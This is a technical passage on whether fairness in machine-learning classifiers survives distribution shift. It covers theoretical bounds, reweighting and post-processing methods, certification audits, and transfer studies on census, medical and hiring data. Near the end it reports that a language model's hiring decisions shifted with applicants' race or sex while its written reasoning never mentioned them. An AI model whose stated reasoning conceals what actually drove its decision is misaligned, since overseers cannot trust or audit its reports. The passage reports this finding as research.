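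Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off directly against guarantees that fairness will transfer, because the bound grows with TPR − FPR. The trade-off holds for demographic parity, but it is a weak reason to prefer a less accurate classifier, since a random classifier is stable only because it ignores who will repay.

Their bound for covariate shift compares the old and new features. Let ω(x) be the probability of features x in a group's new population divided by their probability in the old one, and let β be the group's old selection rate. For each group, the gap can grow by at most

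√(β(1 − β) × Var[ω])

The variance is taken over the old population. The new selection rate is the average over that population of ω(x) times the decision. Since ω(x) averages 1, the change in the selection rate is the covariance of ω(x) with the decision, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations.

In the covariate-shift example, the share of group B scoring 0.8 fell from a half to a quarter, and the share scoring 0.2 rose from a half to three quarters. So ω is 0.5 for the half of the old population that scored 0.8 and 1.5 for the half that scored 0.2, with a variance of 0.25. Since β is 0.5, the bound is √(0.25 × 0.25), or 25 points, and the selection rate did fall by 25 points. If an equally large change had instead affected a feature unrelated to the decision, the bound would still be 25 points, but the selection rate wouldn't have changed. The calculation doesn't use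 the labels, so the bound also holds if they change.

The bound is largest for groups with a selection rate near 50%. This can mislead anyone who uses the 80% rule, which concerns ratios. With the same variance and a selection rate of 5%, the bound is 11 points, enough for the rate to fall to zero.

Equal opportunity is harder to bound under covariate shift, because the features affect both who is selected and who is positive. Chen and colleagues first find the lowest and highest TPR that each group could have, which is the difficult part, and then take the most unfavourable combination. If group A's TPR could be anywhere from 75% to 85% and group B's from 60% to 80%, the worst gap is 25 percentage points.

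They compared their bounds with census records of about 1.6 million people, using models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. A statistical test suggested that US states differed mainly in the features, while within a state it was mainly the label that changed from 2014 to 2018. Neither pattern fitted the bounds' assumptions exactly. For changes over time, the prevalence bound was higher than the actual increase in unfairness but of the same order of magnitude. For moves between states, the covariate bound on demographic parity was useful only for some of the thresholds they tried.

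### Several changes at once

A lender can't simply add Chen and colleagues' bounds together for a compound shift. If applicants' incomes change first and prevalence changes afterwards, the second bound depends on the classifier's true and false positive rates after the first change, and the lender has no data from the population at that stage.

Schrouff and colleagues developed a method for finding which changes have occurred, using a small labelled sample from the new population. They first draw a causal graph. In the graph for skin disease, age and sex influence which conditions people have, and all of these influence what a photograph shows. They then test each part of the graph separately. For example, to see whether the conditions have changed, they weight patients so that age and sex match in the two populations, then compare how common the conditions are. The results depend on the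 graph, and a small sample may miss real differences.

They applied the tests to a model trained on American teledermatology cases and used on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older (median age 44, compared with 40). Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in frequency. The photographs also differed among patients with the same age, sex and condition. All three parts had shifted, so the data met none of the conditions that would have guaranteed that fairness transferred.

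## Can fairness be guaranteed before the shift is seen?

The tests that showed what had changed in the Colombian skin cases need labels from the new population, which a developer often gets only after a classifier has been in use for months. Several methods are meant to secure fairness before then. Some use unlabelled data from the new population, while others need only the likely sizes of its groups or a limit on how much it can differ from the training population. All of them assume that some part of the distribution stays the same.

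### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

Suppose 80% of a lender's past applicants had salaried jobs and 20% were self-employed, but the split in a new region is even. The lender can count each salaried person 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times in training and each self-employed person 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. In general, the weight for someone with features x is the share of the new population with those features, divided by the share of the old population with them. If people with the same features repay equally often in both places (covariate shift), training on the weighted records approximates training on the new region, and the lender needs no labels from there to do it.

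Large weights make the results less precise. In this example, 1,000 past applicants give about as much precision as an unweighted sample of 640. If only 2% of them had been self-employed, each of those 20 people would count 25 times, and the 1,000 would give about as much precision as an unweighted sample of 78.

Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, added fairness to this reweighting. They considered developers who know people's groups in only one of the two populations:

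- If the old records include group membership, the developer looks for weights as close as possible to the covariate-shift weights, but requires the weighted prevalence to be nearly equal across groups. The paper calls this prevalence-constrained covariate shift (PCCS).
- If only the new data include group membership, the developer trains a model and measures how far the groups' average scores differ in the new population. A program then adjusts the weights on the old cases to reduce that difference, and trains again. This is target-fair covariate shift (TFCS).

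The researchers tested both on two shifts. In the first, a model trained on Americans earning less than $21,000 a year predicted which higher earners would have high medical costs. In the second, a model trained on mobile-phone loans in one East African country predicted repayment in another, using data modelled on a real lender's. The table gives the AUC (the chance that a positive case scores higher than a negative one) and the largest difference in selection rates between any two of four groups.

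| Method | Medical costs: AUC | Medical costs: largest gap | Loans: AUC | Loans: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.799 | 30.2 points | 0.642 | 8.1 points |
| Covariate-shift weights only | 0.786 | 21.1 points | 0.639 | 7.2 points |
| Kamiran and Calders's reweighing | 0.799 | 18.5 points | 0.640 | 7.7 points |
| PCCS | 0.788 | 14.3 points | 0.630 | 3.3 points |
| TFCS | 0.708 | 3.4 points | 0.639 | 4.4 points |

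Correcting for the shift narrowed the gaps but did not improve the AUC in either case. However, Coston and colleagues warn that moving a model can reduce or increase discrimination, depending on the application. The very low gap for TFCS on medical costs came from a deliberately extreme setting, which explains the large fall in AUC.

Neither method has a theorem about fairness. PCCS balances the training data, which makes equal scores more likely but doesn't ensure them. TFCS measures the disparity on the new population, so the developer can see whether the method has worked. It can do this because demographic parity doesn't depend on labels.

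### When the criterion needs labels

Equal opportunity compares people whose true label is positive, and unlabelled data doesn't show who they are. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Ashkan Rezaei and colleagues replace the missing labels with pessimistic guesses. Their method is a game between a predictor, which is optimised for accuracy and fairness on the new population, and an adversary, which assigns labels to that population to make the predictor do badly.

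The adversary must choose labels using a rule that reproduces certain known averages in the old population, such as the average income of people who repay. In the new population, the rule must also match a preliminary model's estimate of how many people in each group are positive. The predictor then minimises its loss on the adversary's labels plus a penalty for unequal true positive rates. A search adjusts the penalty until the expected difference in those rates, measured on the adversary's labels, is zero.

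Without the fairness penalty, the solution multiplies the log-odds of each prediction by the density ratio, which is how common a person's features were in the old population divided by how common they are in the new one. Suppose the evidence would normally give someone a 90% chance of repaying, or odds of 9 to 1. If people like them are four times as common in the new population, the density ratio is ¼ and the odds become 9 to the power of ¼, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a 63% chance. The model's predictions are therefore less confident for people who were relatively rare in the old population, whereas reweighting would have given those few cases a large influence on the model.

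A zero gap on the adversary's labels doesn't limit the gap on the true labels, because the adversary maximizes a combination of loss and unfairness rather than unfairness alone, and because the estimated number of people with positive labels in each group may be wrong. The method therefore protects against one kind of worst case but doesn't bound unfairness once the classifier is deployed.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with three strengths of shift each. It had the smallest average gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 cases, and in four of those its error rate was also no higher than the best alternative's. The researchers made the shifts by sampling people according to their features, so covariate shift held by design. Even so, on a dataset about drug use the results were very sensitive to the estimated density ratios when the shift was small. The researchers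 had estimated these ratios from only two summary dimensions of the features, and estimating them would be harder for a lender with hundreds of features.

### Estimating a change in prevalence

If, within each group, the prevalence has changed but the distribution of features among people with the same label has not, unlabelled data can be used to estimate the new prevalence. For example, suppose a classifier selects 80% of the positive people in a group and 20% of the negative ones. If it selects 50% of the group in the new population, the new prevalence p satisfies 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 50%.

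Asiaee and Aryan build on this in a procedure called TAP-GPPS, short for target-aware post-processing under group-conditional prior probability shift:

1. Train a calibrated model on the old data.
2. Estimate each group's new prevalence, either with the equation above or by repeatedly correcting the scores and averaging them until the estimate settles.
3. Multiply the odds of everyone's score by the new odds of a positive label in their group, divided by the old odds.
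4. For a range of possible selection rates, find the threshold in each group that produces that rate.
5. Choose the selection rate with the lowest estimated error.

The last step works without new labels because a group's error rate is p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's prevalence. The true and false positive rates come from the old data, and p is estimated from the new data. Asiaee and Aryan proved that the resulting estimates approach the true values as both samples grow. The margin of error is much larger when the classifier is less informative. If TPR − FPR is 0.6, a one-point error in the measured selection rate changes the estimated prevalence by 1.7 points, but if it is 0.1, the change is 10 points. In a simulation, about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough to bring the gap in selection rates below 5 points.

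The next table shows results from simulated data in which prevalence changed from 30% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 30% in the other. The equalised odds gap is the sum of the differences between the groups in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equalised odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.7% | 10.6 points | 2.9 points | 14.4 points |
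| New thresholds, uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 2.3 points | 14.9 points | 23.5 points |
| TAP-GPPS | 81.0% | 2.0 points | 15.2 points | 22.9 points |

Correcting the scores barely improved demographic parity. This is expected, because the correction preserves the ranking within each group, so a given selection rate picks the same people with or without it. The correction can affect only which selection rate the procedure chooses. A lender that wants demographic parity can count its decisions in the new population and adjust the thresholds, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

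The procedure also broke equalised odds, which would have still held after this shift if the lender had not changed the model. On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points when the groups' prevalences moved to 20% and 25%, and by 2.5 points when they moved to 15% and 40%. The group-specific thresholds require the lender to know every new applicant's group, which may be illegal.

### A test that can return no model

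Giguere and colleagues' method, Shifty, doesn't need individual records from the new population. As Barrainkua and colleagues describe it, the user supplies the proportions of certain demographic groups in that population, or a range for each. Shifty splits the training data into two parts. It trains a classifier on one part with any fair-classification method, and uses the other to calculate an upper limit on how unfair the classifier could be after the shift. Shifty returns the classifier if this limit is low enough and returns nothing otherwise.

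Take the lender that approves 60% of younger men and older women, and 40% of older men and younger women. Men and women have equal selection rates while half of each sex is older. Suppose the lender expects that share to be somewhere between 40% and 60% next year and will accept a gap of 5 points between the sexes. The largest gap in that range is 4 points, but the lender has to estimate it from a sample. With 1,000 held-out people in each of the four subgroups, the 95% upper limit is about 6.6 points, and Shifty returns no model. With 10,000 in each, the limit is about 4.8 points, and the same classifier passes. (These figures assume that the sample happens to match the true rates.)

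Shifty guarantees at most a 5% chance of returning a classifier that will be too unfair. This doesn't mean that 95% of the classifiers it returns are fair. If a developer submitted only unfair classifiers, Shifty would reject nearly all of them, but every one it returned would be unfair. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps testing new models on the same held-out data until one passes.

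Shifty assumes that the distribution of features and labels stays the same within each subgroup. The user must also know which subgroups' proportions will change. If the lender prepares for a change in applicants' ages but their occupations change instead, the test offers no protection.

Shifty can only choose among models trained on the original data, which limits how fair its choice can be. Even when *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) gave Shifty the exact distribution of the test data, Shifty was less fair than a method that corrects the training data and trains a new model. Shifty's measured disparity was 0.024 on simulated data and 0.029 on COMPAS when demographic parity was the only target, but 0.063 and 0.162 when it had to meet two criteria at once. Computing time is another limitation, since Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees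 under Demographic Shift*, needed 80 hours of running time to repeat the original experiments.

### Shifts known only by their size

An auditor who doesn't know what will change may still be willing to assume that the change will be small. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) measures the size of the change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount by which people's features would have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other. The auditor picks a limit δ and calculates the largest fairness gap in any population within δ of the data.

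In the simplest version, no individual's features move by more than δ, so decisions can change only for people within δ of the classifier's decision boundary. The gap in selection rates widens most if everyone just below the boundary in the favoured group moves above it, and everyone just above it in the other group moves below. If the gap is 3 points now, and 1% of each group lies within δ above the boundary and 1% within δ below, the worst-case gap is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points.

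Ehyaei and colleagues also give a quicker sufficient condition, which divides the share of people who are near the boundary by the smaller group's share of the population. If the smaller group makes up 10%, this condition allows for a gap of 3 + 2/0.1 = 23 points, because everyone near the boundary might belong to that group. An auditor who knows people's groups should use the exact calculation.

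Other versions limit only the average movement. The researchers' program, DRUNE, first calculates how far each person is from the boundary. It then allocates the permitted movement to the decisions that widen the gap most per unit of movement, until none is left. The certificate depends on how the auditor scales the features, for example on whether a £1,000 change in income counts as a larger move than an extra year of age.

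A more serious limit is that the calculation rules out any change to a person's group or label, so every population it considers has the same number of people in each combination of group and label. No value of δ covers a change in prevalence or group sizes. A classifier could pass the audit with nobody near its boundary and still lose demographic parity if prevalence rose in one group. The audit also assumes that the recorded labels and groups are correct.

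The finite-sample theorem is weaker than its description implies. It guarantees that, with enough data, the largest gap within the permitted movement around the sample is at least as large as the true gap in the population the sample came from. The permitted movement then covers sampling error, but not necessarily a further shift. To cover a shift of size δ as well, the researchers recommend raising the limit on movement to δ + α/√N, where N is the sample size and α is a constant that depends on the type of model.

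Their main experiment follows the same pattern. They drew 1,000 home-loan applicants from a larger dataset, trained a classifier, and compared its worst-case gap for δ = 0.01 with its actual gap on the full dataset. Over 10,000 repetitions, the worst-case gap was usually larger. This is useful evidence about small samples, which gave very unstable fairness measurements on several of the study's datasets, but the experiment doesn't test a move to a different population.

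A developer who understands the cause of a shift may not need to assume a limit on its size. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) starts from a causal graph and uses only features whose relationship with the label does not change under the shift. Its assumptions also keep the fairness constraint the same in every population. Under these assumptions, no fair predictor has a lower worst-case loss than the one the method produces. But the developer needs the right graph, and Rezaei and colleagues note that getting it is usually difficult.

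### When the groups grow or shrink

A general limit on the size of the shift can be much too broad when a user cares about one particular change. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the training data and could make up anything from 20% to 80% of the new population. Taturyan and colleagues calculate that a limit based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence would have to be 0.53 to cover this range. A limit that large would also include a population in which a classifier that used to approve half of that group approves none of it. The user would then learn very little from the worst case about the change they had in mind.

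Their alternative considers only changes in π, one group's share of the population. It uses the link described earlier between the gap in selection rates and the overall rate. The gap is a Lipschitz constant, meaning that it limits how fast the overall rate can change as π changes. With a gap of 40 points, a 10-point change in π moves the overall rate by 4 points.

The training method asks for more than a small gap. It also tries to keep the overall rate near a chosen target t as π varies:

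average of (rate − t)² = gap² × variance of π + (average rate − t)²

The method picks a range of group shares, samples from it at random, and trains a separate model for each sample, weighting the data to match. It then searches for the mixture of these models that has the lowest average loss while keeping the left-hand side below a limit. This search is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves efficiently.

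Suppose the range runs from 10% to 90% and the limit keeps the root-mean-square difference between the rate and t within 2 points. Apart from sampling error, the theorem then guarantees a gap of at most 8.7 points between the groups. The overall rate is also guaranteed to stay within 2 points of t when the groups are equal in size, and within 5.5 points anywhere in the range. With a range of only 40% to 60%, the same limit would allow a gap of 35 points, because small changes in the groups' shares barely move the overall rate even when the groups differ widely.

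For demographic parity, the method assumes that features and labels stay fixed within each group. The gap between the two groups then wouldn't change even without the method, so the new guarantee mainly concerns the overall rate. That rate matters to a hospital with a fixed number of places on a programme, but the guarantee adds little protection against unequal treatment.

In Taturyan and colleagues' experiments on Adult and COMPAS, their method kept the overall rate closest to the target in every setting. On Adult, it lost more accuracy than the alternatives when near-equal selection rates were required, but under equal opportunity all methods were within half a percentage point of one another in accuracy. When they trained models on Californian census data and applied them to 11 other states, their method again stayed closest to the target, though its rate still varied somewhat with the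 states' racial make-up. They attribute this variation to the states not differing in exactly the way the theory assumes.

### How could a user tell that the assumption is wrong?

Unlabelled data can fit two kinds of shift equally well. In the earlier group, everyone scored 0.8 or 0.2, and the share scoring 0.8 fell from a half to a quarter. Under covariate shift, the scores are still correct and prevalence is 35%. Under a prevalence shift, the calculation in TAP-GPPS gives a prevalence of 8%, and people who score 0.8 now have only a 27% chance of repaying. A lender that assumes covariate shift will keep approving people who score 0.8, while one that assumes a prevalence shift will refuse the whole group. More unlabelled data would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't show which assumption is right.

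Some mistakes are easier to detect.

| Method | What it holds fixed | A sign that this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and the robust game | The chance of a positive label for people with given features | Scores that no longer match outcomes in a new labelled sample |
| TAP-GPPS | The features of people with each label in each group | New scores that no mixture of the old positive and negative cases could produce |
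| Shifty, and stable training for demographic parity | Features and labels within each subgroup | A change in the selection rate within a subgroup |
| Wasserstein audits | The share of people in each combination of group and label | A change in a group's share of applicants |

If a classifier selects 80% of people with positive labels and 20% of those with negative labels, a change in prevalence alone cannot produce a selection rate of 15%, so a rate that low would show that something else had changed. But unchanged selection rates don't rule out a harmful shift. Repayment could fall while selection rates within every subgroup stay the same, because the classifier uses only the features.

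A few labels are often enough to choose between two explanations. In the example with two scores, if the lender approved 50 people who score 0.8, it would expect 40 to repay under covariate shift and about 13 under a prevalence shift. It would not need to know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would still have to wait until the loans had run long enough to show who defaults, and applicants might change again in the meantime.

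## What happens when fair models are moved to new places, years and settings?

Researchers created most of the shifts described so far, so they knew what had changed. A few studies have instead moved models to new places and years, where nobody controlled what changed.

### Other states and later years

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The data cover every state from 2014 to 2018. The main task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, as in the Adult dataset.

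"Retiring Adult" proposed replacing the Adult dataset, which more than 300 fairness papers had used, partly because of its income threshold. In 1994, $50,000 was higher than the incomes of 76% of people in the data, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model could therefore be right about most women and Black people by predicting that their incomes were below the threshold. With a threshold near $25,000, fairness constraints reduced accuracy considerably more, so experiments on Adult may underestimate the usual loss of accuracy.

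Ding and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on the new data and applied three methods to equalise selection rates between races: learned representations, the reductions approach and group-specific thresholds. Even before they moved any model, the results varied between states. The group-specific thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others.

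They then set thresholds to achieve demographic parity in one state and used the model in the other 49. Parity in the first state was often a poor predictor of the gap in the others, and both accuracy and fairness could rise or fall.

Time made much less difference. Models trained on nationwide data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap in selection rates hardly changed, with or without a fairness method.

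Ding and colleagues did not explain why the gaps stayed stable. Perhaps mainly the labels changed over these years, as Chen and colleagues found on similar census data. Ordinary wage growth would change the labels in this way, because it pushes more people with the same job and education above a fixed $50,000. This would explain the stable gaps in selection rates, since those rates don't depend on labels. It would not by itself explain why gaps in true positive rates, which are calculated from the labels, were also stable. The four years also included no recession, which makes them a fairly easy test.

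Training a separate model for each state helped only a little. With group-specific thresholds, local training raised nationwide accuracy from 79.2% to 80.2%, and the gap in selection rates was below one percentage point with or without it. Models without a fairness constraint gained about as much accuracy from local training, so the improvement probably had little to do with the fairness method.

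### Medical models at new sites

The skin-condition model that Schrouff and colleagues moved from the United States to Colombia looked fair on the American cases, although no fairness method had been applied to it. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on the American cases and by as much as 12.86 points in Colombia.

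Their second study did test a fairness method, but within a single hospital. Using records from a medical centre in Boston, they trained a model on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients from the cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones.

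Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units.

| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap before adjustment | 7 points | about 7 points |
| Accuracy gap after adjustment | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalised odds gap before adjustment | – | 0.05 |
| Equalised odds gap after adjustment | almost 0 | 0.16 |

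The adjustment worked where it was made but tripled the equalised odds gap in the cardiac units. The reversal for patients aged 45 to 64 may help explain this, because a correction that helps a disadvantaged group in one unit can add to that group's advantage in another. Adjusting for demographic parity instead gave no improvement in the cardiac units.

The cardiac patients were older, 65% of them were men (compared with 50%), and their other illnesses and treatments differed. The reason for admission probably drove many of these differences, but it wasn't one of the model's inputs. Keeping only features with a stable link to the label would have left none.

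Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as how much more often a model missed illness in one group than in another.

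On the Boston images, an ordinary model for detecting enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults, and some fairness methods closed it with little loss of overall performance.

Models that performed better overall in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites. In another 3, the correlation was positive but weak. In the remaining 8, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age.

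When one model trained in California judged whether X-rays were free of disease, it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women there about equally often. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, opening a gap between them.

Yang and colleagues also compared rules a hospital could use to choose a model before it has any data from the new site. They tested the rules across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and patient grouping. Choosing the model whose internal representation revealed least about patients' groups worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. The best training method used an adversary to remove that group information.

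This is more encouraging for learned representations than the impossibility theorems of Lechner and colleagues might suggest, because a method without a universal guarantee can still do well on average across real hospitals. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's p-values imply. One is about 10⁻⁹⁴, which is too small to come from a rank test on 42 results per method. The test apparently compared 1,000 random resamples of the results, and drawing more resamples lowers the p-value without adding evidence. The 42 combinations also share datasets and models, so they aren't independent.

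A later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at new sites. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients they detect, stayed above 85% in most tests. These figures are for patients overall, so they don't show whether performance fell more for some groups than for others.

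### Searching for data that break a fairness practice

Testing at real sites is slow, and each site provides only one example of a shift. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, generated new populations by computer and searched them for cases where common advice fails:

1. A program infers a causal graph from a real dataset. The data often can't settle the direction of every arrow, so several graphs fit equally well. On Adult, for instance, the arrow between sex and occupation could point either way.
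2. A statistical model estimates the strength of each link and generates artificial people from each graph. The program discards any who are too unlike the real ones.
3. The researchers train a classifier on each artificial dataset with and without a fairness practice, such as dropping certain features, and measure how the practice changes the gap in true positive rates.
4. The search looks for two similar datasets where the same practice narrows the gap in one and widens it in the other.

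The researchers applied this to six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. They then repeated it with a prevalence shift, adding a random amount to people's chance of a positive label. The table gives the range of changes the search found with logistic regression. Negative numbers mean the gap narrowed.

| Practice | No shift | Prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|
| Drop features with no significant link to the label (SelectFpr) | −14 to +10 points | −1 to +12 points |
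| Keep at least half of the features, choosing the most predictive (SelectKBest) | −14 to +29 points | −27 to +16 points |
| Keep the most predictive tenth of features (SelectPercentile) | −44 to +96 points | −33 to +41 points |
| Drop the protected attribute | −55 to 0 points | −26 to +24 points |

SelectFpr was the steadiest. Under the shift, it changed the gap by no more than 2 points on four of the six datasets, but widened it by 8 points on COMPAS and 12 on a heart disease dataset. The paper's introduction calls SelectFpr robust under shift, but the results section says that all four practices lacked robustness.

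SelectFpr also had little benefit to preserve, since it never narrowed the gap by more than a point after the shift. It is probably steady because it removes few features, as nearly every feature in a dataset of tens of thousands of people has a statistically significant link to the label. SelectPercentile removes far more and would keep only one of the ten features in the study's version of Adult.

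Dropping the protected attribute lost the most effectiveness under a shift. Without a shift, it narrowed the gap or left it unchanged on every dataset in the table, but with a shift it could widen the gap on all six. The paper's text and tables disagree in places. For example, the text describes a 9-point increase on Adult without a shift. The general ranking of the practices is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

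Monjezi and colleagues also tested two kinds of post-processing without a prevalence shift. They judged Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and calibrated equalised odds, which tries to reduce error-rate differences while keeping scores calibrated, robust in 2 of 15. With logistic regression on Adult, the thresholds narrowed the gap by 10 points in one artificial dataset and widened it by 27 in another. That is surprising if the thresholds were meant to equalise true positive rates, so they may have been set for another criterion, such as demographic parity.

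A search like this finds the worst cases but doesn't show how common they are. On the original datasets, the three feature-selection rules changed the gap by at most 5 points. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several variables at once. The intensive care study shows that this assumption can be unrealistic.

### A stress test that most methods passed

Brown and Dai (2020), in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained logistic regression and five fairness methods on data with biased labels, then changed the prevalence, the label bias or both in the test data. The methods included reweighing, Feldman and colleagues' repair, and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. They used a synthetic dataset and a version of Adult with race as the protected attribute.

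For the vast majority of combinations of method and fairness measure, performance held up across all the versions of the data. There were two clear exceptions:

- **Calibrated equalised odds** depended heavily on the kind of bias in the training labels. It behaved differently when the bias gave some negative people in the advantaged group positive labels, as well as giving some positive people in the disadvantaged group negative ones. The amount of bias mattered much less.
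- **Reweighing** could look unfair when the test labels had this two-way bias, even though the classifier was fair on the true labels. An auditor with only the biased labels might therefore reject a fair model.

The design explains much of the difference from the hospital results. In the synthetic data, the only feature besides group was a score that averaged 5 for positive people and 2 for negative people, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.5 would classify 93% of them correctly. Among people with the same label, the scores had the same distribution in both groups, and this didn't change when prevalence did. The theory of shift already predicts that equalised odds will carry over under those conditions. The training data also had equal true prevalence in both groups, as several bias-correction methods require.

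Brown and Dai changed one or two known quantities, whereas in the hospital studies patients, illnesses and images all changed together. Brown and Dai also tested a fixed grid of changes, while Monjezi and colleagues searched for failures. So the results don't contradict each other. Calibrated equalised odds did badly in both stress tests, so it is the method with the clearest evidence against it.

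### Hiring with language models

Employers can now screen applicants by describing the task to a language model in a prompt, without training it on past hiring decisions. The fairness intervention may be only a sentence telling the model to ignore race and sex. The relevant shift is then from the prompt used in testing to the one used in hiring.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real CVs from information technology workers. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, so any difference in interview rates came from the name. They used four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results.

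In simple prompts, the instructions kept the racial gaps close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

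When gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female applicants. Removing references to diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning didn't reveal the bias. On 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

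#### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers. They edited these activations in four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group.
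2. Take the difference between the averages, with some rescaling, as the direction that represents race or sex.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. During screening, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it unchanged.

For one protected attribute, the edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint. If one group averages 3 along u and the other averages 1, then b is 2. An activation at 2.7 moves to 2, and so does one at 0.9.

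In tests on four open models, the edit usually reduced the gap to below 1 point and always to below 2.5 points, although the directions came from invented scenarios rather than CVs. It also helped when the CVs had no names but still hinted at race by mentioning membership of an alumni network, for instance that of Howard University, a historically Black university.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. It's hard to tell from these scores whether the model still picks good applicants, which the study didn't measure. To make the edit, an employer needs access to the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide. As with the admissions essays, passing a name-swapping test is weak evidence of fairness.

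#### Evidence from 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, using 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

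The gaps are in the same direction as in Karvonen and Marks but much smaller. The prompts named the employer and location but included no description of company culture, top-10% rule or anti-bias instruction. The study therefore doesn't test whether such instructions fail in realistic prompts, or whether internal edits work.

An audit that reports only the average gap can also miss most of a model's sensitivity to names. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3-point gap, the two applicants received different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. By the paper's figures, about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the white-sounding one, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

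*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the doubts about instructions. It compared models told to disregard race and gender with models that never received this information. The instructions only partly reduced the bias, and they tended to move the models' answers further from those they gave without the information, often by making them say yes more.

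The direction of bias can also depend on the type of system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit of systems that use embeddings to match CVs to jobs. These systems favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men fared worst. An employer that used such a system to find candidates and a chat model to screen them could have opposite biases at the two stages, and a fixed bonus for one group would worsen the bias at one stage.
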